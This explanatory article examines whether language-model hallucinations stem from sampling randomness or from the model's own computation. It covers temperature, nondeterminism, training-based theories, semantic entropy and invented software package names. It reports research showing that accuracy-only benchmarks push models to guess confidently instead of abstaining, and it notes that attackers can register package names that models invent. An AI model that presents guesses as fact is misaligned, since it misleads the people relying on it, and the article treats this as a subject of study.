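# Do language-model hallucinations reflect the model's internal workings or sampling noise, and how do prompts steer them?

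## What a hallucination is and how a model chooses its words

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a prompt (a user's question, plus any instructions around it), computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is correct, but they sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present plausible but false or unsupported statements as fact.

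Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a false statement could be an accident of that random choice, or it could be what the model's computation favoured beforehand. A user can remove most accidental falsehoods by turning the randomness down, or by asking several times and keeping the most common answer. But if the computation favoured the falsehood, both methods will return it more reliably.

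### Hallucination and confabulation

In an ordinary hallucination, Air Canada's support chatbot told a customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after their ticket was issued. The real policy allowed no claims after booking, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer damages for the error.

A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in what the model knows or can observe, including about itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each chatbot gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

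Some authors want "confabulation" to replace "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They think "confabulation", which means producing false details without intent to deceive, fits better, though they concede that fewer people understand the word. The US standards agency, NIST, uses it as the official term in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The word still describes something people do, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that human and machine confabulation are alike in observable behaviour but have fundamentally different mechanisms.

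A bigger nuisance for readers of this literature is that two groups use "confabulation" in narrow senses that are nearly opposites. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes not, under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the same word for answers that stay wrong under every rephrasing, instruction and randomness setting they try. If any of these changes brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. (Yarin Gal is an author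 of both papers.)

Kim and colleagues' test gives a usable definition of what a model "knows". A model knows something if some equivalent wording of the question elicits the correct answer, with no hints and no further training. They also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so hallucination rates from different papers may measure different things.

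### From prompt to next word

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its computation. Given a prompt, the model combines the prompt's tokens with its weights to compute a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. From the last activations, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The prompt and the weights completely determine the activations and logits, so chance plays no part up to this point.

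A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The next step, sampling, is the only random one. The program draws one token according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The formula is undefined at a temperature of exactly zero, so "temperature zero" conventionally means greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random.

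Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A's probability is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.5, dividing the logits by the temperature doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, and A's probability rises to about 0.87.

| Candidate | Logit | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
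|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 | always |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | never |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 | never |

Temperature changes the gaps between the candidates' probabilities but never their order. If A is the true answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the errors from 33 in a hundred draws to 13. If A is false and B is true, the same change raises the frequency of A from 67 draws in a hundred to 87, and B appears half as often. In this second case, greedy decoding gives the wrong answer every time.

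*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, does not treat temperature as a remedy for hallucination, because a lower setting reduces the variation between runs but does not correct missing or wrong associations in the weights. The largest test, in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), covers 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them, and a higher temperature did better in the other 36. But for the shorter documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was only about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models exceeded 70.

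A statement usually takes several tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A random draw early in a sentence can therefore lead the model to a false continuation that it would otherwise have given a low probability. The same problem can occur with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of causes and remedies, describes how an early wrong choice spreads through the rest of the text.

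### Why temperature zero still varies

On real servers, greedy decoding often doesn't return the same text every time for the same prompt, although in principle it should. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of additions partly based on the batch's size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

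*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, measures the effect on a large open model. The model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the researchers made the order of additions independent of the batch, all thousand answers were identical.

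These differences matter only when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares 32,640 next-token choices by a small model when it processed texts singly and in batches of 32. The choice changed in 62 places, and each time the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. Repeating the single-text runs gave the same results, so the changes came from the arithmetic rather than ordinary chance.

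A small fork can still have large effects later in the text. Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model, which writes out its working at length, under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Its scores on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at the usual 16-bit precision and did not vary at 32-bit. Forks are also hard to reproduce. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) saw the outputs for one prompt diverge at token 58 in a batch of eight, but the same model produced identical text in five repeats of the experiment. Two greedy runs that disagree are therefore weak evidence of randomness in the model and better evidence that its computation left two continuations nearly tied.

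### Three questions about a false statement

Whether hallucinations are noise is really three questions, which can have different answers. Why does a model make a false statement instead of a true one or an abstention (an admission that it does not know or cannot answer)? What determines which false statement it makes? What does that statement reveal about the model's state? For each question, the expected answer depends on whether the hallucination comes from sampling noise or from a cause inside the model.

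| Question | If sampling noise is responsible | If a cause inside the model is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a falsehood appear? | The true answer has the highest probability and the draw misses it. Greedy decoding mostly removes the error. | The computation scores a falsehood above both the truth and abstention. The error survives greedy decoding. |
| What determines which one? | The draw. Repeated runs scatter over different falsehoods. | Learned associations or the wording of the prompt. The same falsehood keeps coming back. |
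| What does it reveal? | Little. Before the draw, the activations are the same in runs that go right and runs that go wrong. | Missing knowledge, a wrong association or a faulty mechanism, which may leave a trace in the activations before the answer begins. |

Some errors clearly fall in the right-hand column. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt that had produced a confident hallucination. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the answers repeated the same false name. At 0.7, 68% still did for a Mistral model and 72% for a Qwen model, and the correct name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of the samples. At 1.0, the false name appeared less often, but the text became incoherent and the correct name did not replace it. Because the experiment covered only confident errors, it doesn't show what share of all hallucinations behave this way.

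A falsehood that recurs across runs is strong evidence against sampling noise, but falsehoods that vary between runs are weaker evidence against an internal cause, because the model's computation also sets the probabilities used in sampling. Suppose a model has no information about a date and gives a low probability to saying it doesn't know. It spreads its probability thinly over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. The computation then makes a false date likely, and sampling determines which one appears. Different wrong birthdays for the same person on successive attempts fit this account, but invented software names that recur across runs need further explanation.

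Changing a prompt's wording changes the activations, and therefore the logits, before the next token is sampled. If the rate of an error changes with the wording while the temperature stays the same, sampling cannot have caused the change.

### Tools for looking inside a model

To say more about the inner cause, researchers have to examine the model's internal computations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the vector at the final position.

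A layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, in a question about Feynman's birthplace, a head can carry information from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately, and much of the model's recall of facts seems to depend on them.

Single numbers in these vectors rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as French text or the name of a famous athlete. They can measure how strongly a feature is present for any input.

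A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. For comparison with their own method, Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the model's final activations to predict whether its answer was correct. Researchers usually grade such predictors by AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. This probe averaged 0.687 over 30 combinations of model and task, so the activations held some information about errors.

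That is a correlation, and obscurity alone could explain it. Questions about obscure people may produce a recognisable pattern in the activations, and the model may also get more of them wrong. A probe could then predict errors well by detecting obscurity, even if no later layer used that pattern.

Interventions test for causes because they change one thing in the activations and leave the prompt and weights alone. In steering, researchers add or remove a feature by replacing the activation vector $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, then observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on the same sentence about the Colosseum, then copy one component's activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel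 Tower run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that affects the answer.

Interventions can also mislead, because a large change to the activations may move them into a range that no ordinary text produces. The output may then change only because the model has stopped working properly. Careful researchers therefore repeat the intervention with a random vector of the same size, or patch a component that should be irrelevant, and check that the effect goes away.

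## A birthday that changes with every attempt

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday. They told it to give just the day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

This is close to the strongest possible evidence for randomness. The question stayed the same and the answer changed every time, so the model almost certainly picked the date by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the model gave a date when the prompt let it decline, or why false dates were so likely. We also learn little from three attempts about how widely the model spread its probability. Three attempts would produce three different dates 99% of the time if all 365 dates were equally likely, and 72% of the time if there were only ten equally likely dates.

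Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot that follows instructions. They argue that pretraining makes false dates likely and that developers have too little incentive to remove them in post-training.

### Why predicting text produces false dates

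The proof links writing statements to checking them. A model gives a probability to every statement it could write, so it can also serve as a checker that accepts a statement if its probability is above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible false statements and $|E|$ is their number. They then consider a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked evenly from $E$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of this test that the checker gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model writes a falsehood. Then

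$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the source.

Suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample happens to miss 200 of them. The model has learned the other 800 perfectly and, for each of the missing 200, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each known birthday has a probability of 1/1,000 and passes. Each date for the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000 and fails, even when it is the right one. The checker rejects a fifth of the true statements, and true statements make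 up half the test, so it gets 10% wrong. The known birthdays have a total probability of 0.8 in both the model and the source, so $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The model could avoid all of these errors by writing "I don't know" for the 200 people. But in this example the source never contains that answer, so the model would be giving a fifth of its probability to text that doesn't occur there. $\delta$ would rise to 0.2, and the minimum error rate would fall to zero. Pretraining discourages this solution because it scores a model higher for giving high probability to the text that occurs. Whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's score.

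This applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know". It would also predict text very poorly.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can directly count the birthdays missing from a training set, so Kalai and colleagues estimate their share with a method from Alan Turing. In this method, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. Suppose a collection contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one about each of three other people's. Three of the ten are singletons, so about 30% of further birthday statements should be about people who aren't in the collection.

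Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first applied this idea to language models, and the 2025 paper extended it to prompts and abstentions. If $N$ is the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ is the share that are singletons, then for birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

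With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the two middle terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. The theorem's second half guarantees that some calibrated method is wrong no more than 20.1% of the time, so the estimate is tight. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, and the formula gives no useful minimum. Training text mentions national capitals repeatedly, so their singleton rate and minimum error rate are both close to zero, and models do rarely get them wrong.

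The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users' questions resemble those in training, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. A more restrictive assumption is that each answer is random and unrelated to every other fact. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for nationality, which a model can often guess from a person's name.

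Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results are what the theory predicts.

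### Objections to the theory

Invented references are the most awkward case for the theory. Authors, libraries and other papers mention a publication many times, so few publications should be singletons, yet fake citations are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala noticed this in 2023. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reply in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, that the theorem sets only a minimum error rate. A model can also make errors because it represents the facts badly, and a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The reply is correct, but it means that the singleton rate doesn't explain fake citations.

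*Innovation* (2026) shows that the 2023 version's basic bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training set passes a certain size, which might suggest that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoid this conclusion by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities of unseen facts are. The 2025 theorem does something similar by treating every answer as uniformly random. In both versions, the guaranteed error rate depends on the facts being close to arbitrary.

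Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, objects that missing knowledge can't fully explain hallucinations because errors build up within a response. In tests of long answers from the Qwen3 family, 63% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported at the start of a response, against 11% of the largest model's. By the end, the rate had grown by 14% of its starting value for the smallest model, to roughly 72%, and by 153% for the largest, to roughly 28%. Despite the paper's title, the largest model was still much more accurate throughout.

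In Chakrabarti's explanation, sampling helps cause hallucinations by picking a word the model cannot support, which later words then build on. Chakrabarti tested this by adjusting the probabilities during generation to avoid words on which the model's disagreement with a stronger model was far from average. This removed between 35% and 74% of the unsupported claims in six models. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, although Chakrabarti held the average disagreement constant to prevent that. Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this process, because it counts a response as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten.

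### Why later training keeps the guessing

Pretraining alone can't account for DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, because the chatbot also went through post-training, which could have taught it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses on 3,650 such questions scores ten points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" scores zero.

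Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors could score a 5 or 6.

For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question once without mentioning the scoring and once with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

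| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the note, GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini, but it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. With the note, its accuracy rose above o4-mini's and its errors nearly quadrupled. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain. The comparison also bears on whether hallucinations are random, because the model lacked the same facts in both conditions and the prompt determined whether it abstained or gave a false answer.

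Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining costs nothing, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, an error costs three points, and a random guess at a birthday loses almost three points on average.

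They then tested a simple remedy for hallucination under different scoring rules. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, with Grok 4's falling from 49% to 36%. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the remedy raised all four scores. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

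These results show that common benchmarks penalize caution. The experiment didn't train models under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but say they encourage guessing. A stated penalty is also somewhat artificial, since few users tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

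### Measuring the spread of answers

If a model guesses when it lacks a fact, its answers should vary, and that variation can warn us that it is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a measure of this variation, called semantic entropy, in 2024, building on work three of them had published a year earlier. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Measuring it over a model's exact sentences would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so semantic entropy measures it over meanings instead.

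The method has three steps. The researchers sample several answers to the same question, usually ten. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. They then compute

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. The full version computes $p(c)$ from the model's own probabilities for the sampled sentences. A simpler version, which works nearly as well, uses the share of the answers that fall in each group.

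Suppose ten attempts at Kalai's birthday had produced the following dates, in whatever wording.

| Meaning | Answers | $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1 January | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 30 September | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.28. It would be zero if all ten answers gave the same date, and 2.30 if they gave ten different dates.

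Another ten attempts might put 15 June first, but the total would probably be similar, because both sets of answers come from the same probabilities. Sampling picks each date, but the model's probabilities determine how widely the dates vary and how rarely the model declines to answer. Greedy decoding would only hide the guessing, because a user who asked again would get the same date.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, so the models had to answer from memory. For each question, they graded one answer drawn at a temperature of 0.1 and used ten others to measure spread. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy,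 which ignores meaning, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

In one of their examples, a Llama 2 model described a different function for the protein STARD10 in each sample, and the measure correctly flagged the answer. In another, the same model dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 in some samples and just to 1998 in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the measure wrongly flagged a correct answer.

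### Errors that repeated sampling misses

Semantic entropy can't catch errors that the model repeats, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged from the start. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so their semantic entropy was zero, the same as for a correct answer that the model gives every time. Lowering the temperature makes this problem worse, as *HACK* (2025) found for errors that Mistral models make with high certainty.

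Li and colleagues tried to reduce the repetition by training models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. After this training, the models varied their wording on all questions, but the meaning varied mainly when they were wrong. Llama 3's AUROC on the Wikipedia questions rose from 0.705 to between 0.749 and 0.759. Ordinary training on the same task, without the varied wording, raised it to 0.720, so the varied wording accounts for only part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that some repeated errors are less fixed than ten identical answers would imply. Semantic entropy measures only how meaning varies across random draws, so an answer that is stable across draws may still change when someone rewords the question. Kim and colleagues' distinction between kinds of error allows for this.

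In long responses, semantic entropy also becomes worse at detecting errors after the first one. Chakrabarti compared the first unsupported claim in a run of such claims with those that directly followed. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model soon regaining confidence about what should follow once a false claim is in the text. For example, after giving the wrong birthplace in a biography, a model could name a local school with little variation between samples.

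A more practical limit is the amount of computation required. The model has to answer each question several times, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that makes better use of each answer, so it needs 41% fewer of them on average for the same performance.

### Adding noise before the draw

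Sampling varies only the last step of the computation. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, also varied the steps before it. They distinguish the uncertainty in the model's probabilities for the next word from uncertainty about the model itself, since training on slightly different data would have produced slightly different weights. Training many models to measure the second kind would take far too much computation, so they approximated it by adding small random numbers to the activations of one model.

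They added the noise to the MLP outputs in roughly the top third of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. Each answer got its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same from first word to last. This has nearly the same effect as slightly changing the model's weights for the length of one answer.

The first experiment used greedy decoding, so the noise was the only deliberate source of variation. The model answered each of 1,319 school mathematics problems ten times, and its final answers varied more on the problems it got wrong. This is partly because a problem counted as wrong if most of its ten answers were wrong, and widely scattered answers can't be mostly right. The experiment still shows that answers can vary without any random choice of words.

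They then compared the noise with ordinary sampling. Across the problems, the spread of answers from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the spread from sampling alone, so the two measures overlapped only partly. Using both at a temperature of 0.5 raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 24%. A higher temperature could not replace the noise. Without noise, the AUROC levelled off at about 0.72 between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 raised it to as much as 0.79.

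The combination helped in all 15 pairings of five small models with three sets of questions. It raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 on the mathematics problems, but by no more than 0.02 on trivia questions, which are closer to the birthday case. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gains differ because uncertainty accumulates over the many steps of a worked solution, whereas a trivia answer is only a few words long. The combination would still miss an error that persists through both the noise and the draw, such as the invented package names that some models repeat from run to run.

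## Invented software packages that recur across runs and models

Programmers usually build on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people have published in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a chatbot writes code, it often names packages to install, and some of them don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names models invent can publish malicious code under them.

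Invented packages are a better test of randomness than birthdays. A program can check any name against the registry, so researchers can run hundreds of thousands of trials. The number of possible package names is also practically unlimited, compared with only 366 possible birthdays, so a model that made up names at random would almost never repeat one.

### Counting packages that don't exist

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested three OpenAI models and 13 open ones. Half of their prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

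Import statements don't reliably identify packages, because they name modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, a Python programmer installs "opencv-python" but imports "cv2". The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways. They looked for install commands in the response, they gave the code back to the same model and asked which packages it required, and they repeated the original request and asked which packages would help with it. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list of 10 January 2024.

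The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 of these cases (19.7%) the package didn't exist. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for the OpenAI models and 21.7% for the open models.

This method can miscount in both directions. It misses invented names that happen to match real packages, which is more likely in a large registry. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, counted about 3.4 million packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, and 170,000 in Rust's registry. They suggest this is one reason the 11 models they tested seemed to invent fewer packages in JavaScript than in Rust. The method can also count real components as inventions if they aren't in a registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting Python's built-in modules,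 such as "os" and "math", as inventions had inflated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

### Ten more attempts at the same request

To test whether the errors were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. They used four of the models and counted how often the original invented name came back. Of these names, 43% came back in all ten runs, 39% never came back, 15% came back two to nine times, and about 3% came back once.

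If every name had the same chance of appearing in a run, the results could not have had two peaks. The table shows what ten independent runs would produce for different values of that chance.

| Chance of the name in each run | Returns in all ten | Returns in some | Never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
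| 99% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Observed | 43% | 18% | 39% |

If every name had the same chance of returning, that chance would have to be about 92% to produce the 43% in the first column, and almost no name would fail to return. To fit the observed pattern, the model must have been almost certain to write some of the names again and very unlikely to write others again. The names it was almost certain to repeat can't be the result of sampling noise, and semantic entropy would also miss them.

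The names that never returned look more like the example of Kalai's birthday, with the model's probability spread over many plausible names. But the test only recorded whether the original name returned, so the later runs may have contained other invented names. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often the model would get the answer right on another attempt.

There are two reasons not to treat the 43% as a fixed property of these models. Built-in modules would tend to return in every run, so if the registry check counted some of them as invented, the peak at ten is too high. The peak also depends on the temperature. A name with a 67% chance of appearing in each run at temperature 1 would appear in all ten about 2% of the time. If halving the temperature raised that chance to 87%, the name would appear in all ten about 25% of the time.

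### Inventions that survive without a random draw

Sampling adds some errors. When Spracklen and colleagues varied the temperature, the OpenAI models' hallucination rates rose slightly between 0 and 1 and then sharply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 2. The open models, which allowed temperatures up to 5, named more invented packages than real ones at the highest settings.

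If most inventions at ordinary temperatures were unlucky draws, blocking improbable tokens should have prevented them. The researchers tried three common ways of doing this:

- Keep only the 5, 10 or 15 likeliest tokens (top-k).
- Keep only the likeliest tokens that together make up 40%, 60% or 80% of the probability (top-p).
- Drop any token less than 10%, 20% or 30% as likely as the top one (min-p).

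None of the settings helped, and the rate of invented packages rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. The false names must have consisted mostly of tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

Spracklen and colleagues inferred that greedy decoding would still produce fictitious packages. Their temperature test supports this for the OpenAI models, which invented only slightly fewer packages at temperature 0 than at 1. Djire and colleagues compared seven remedies on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Greedy decoding gave the best average balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending useful ones. But when the prompts contained made-up package names, giving the model information from the package registry and having it check and revise its own answer both worked better than any change to the decoding.

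Adding randomness doesn't fix many answers either. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a coding assistant that retried at a higher temperature whenever its detector flagged a package. With Llama 3.1 8B, the retry produced clean code in 28 of 114 cases. A larger Llama model then received 85 of the remaining failures and fixed 14. However, about half of the flagged names were registered packages that only looked suspicious, so these figures are a rough measure of how persistent invented names are.

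In one example from *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) asked a coding model for a web framework that supports WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting Python programs to web servers. Before any token was drawn, the model gave high probabilities to packages called "wsgi" and "asgi", which the researchers' registry check classed as non-existent. It gave almost no probability to "uvicorn", a real package that does the job. The model seems to have turned the names of the standards in the request into package names.

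The researchers then retrained the model on its own output to make the tokens of real package names more likely and those of invented names less likely. In this example, nearly all the probability moved from the two false names to real alternatives. On 40 reworded requests that weren't used in training, the overall rate at which DeepSeek-Coder 7B invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6%. Training with only one of the two adjustments left the rate at about 12%. The model had already produced the real names used in training, so many of its original errors probably came from ranking a false name above a real one it could write.

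Real packages often have names that describe their purpose. A model that has learned this convention can easily produce a suitable name for a package that nobody has written. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes similar inventions in code, such as nonexistent web domains and GitHub accounts.

### Models that recognise their own inventions

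Spracklen and colleagues also showed models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek correctly classified more than 75% of the names from their own output. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid.

Three of the four models could often reject package names they had recommended themselves. The researchers suggest that models implicitly understand their own error patterns. But GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on names from other models than on its own, and DeepSeek did about equally well on both. A simpler explanation is that these models have some general knowledge of which packages exist, or of what real package names look like, and don't fully use it when they write code.

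Prompting models to use this knowledge helped only modestly. In a further experiment, each model checked the packages it had named and tried again, up to five times, if it judged any of them invalid. DeepSeek's rate of invention fell from 16.1% to 13.0%, and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 25.5%. Even when a model correctly rejects an invented name, it may invent another to replace it.

Additional training on responses that contained only valid packages reduced DeepSeek's rate of invented packages much more, to 2.7%. However, the model's score on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

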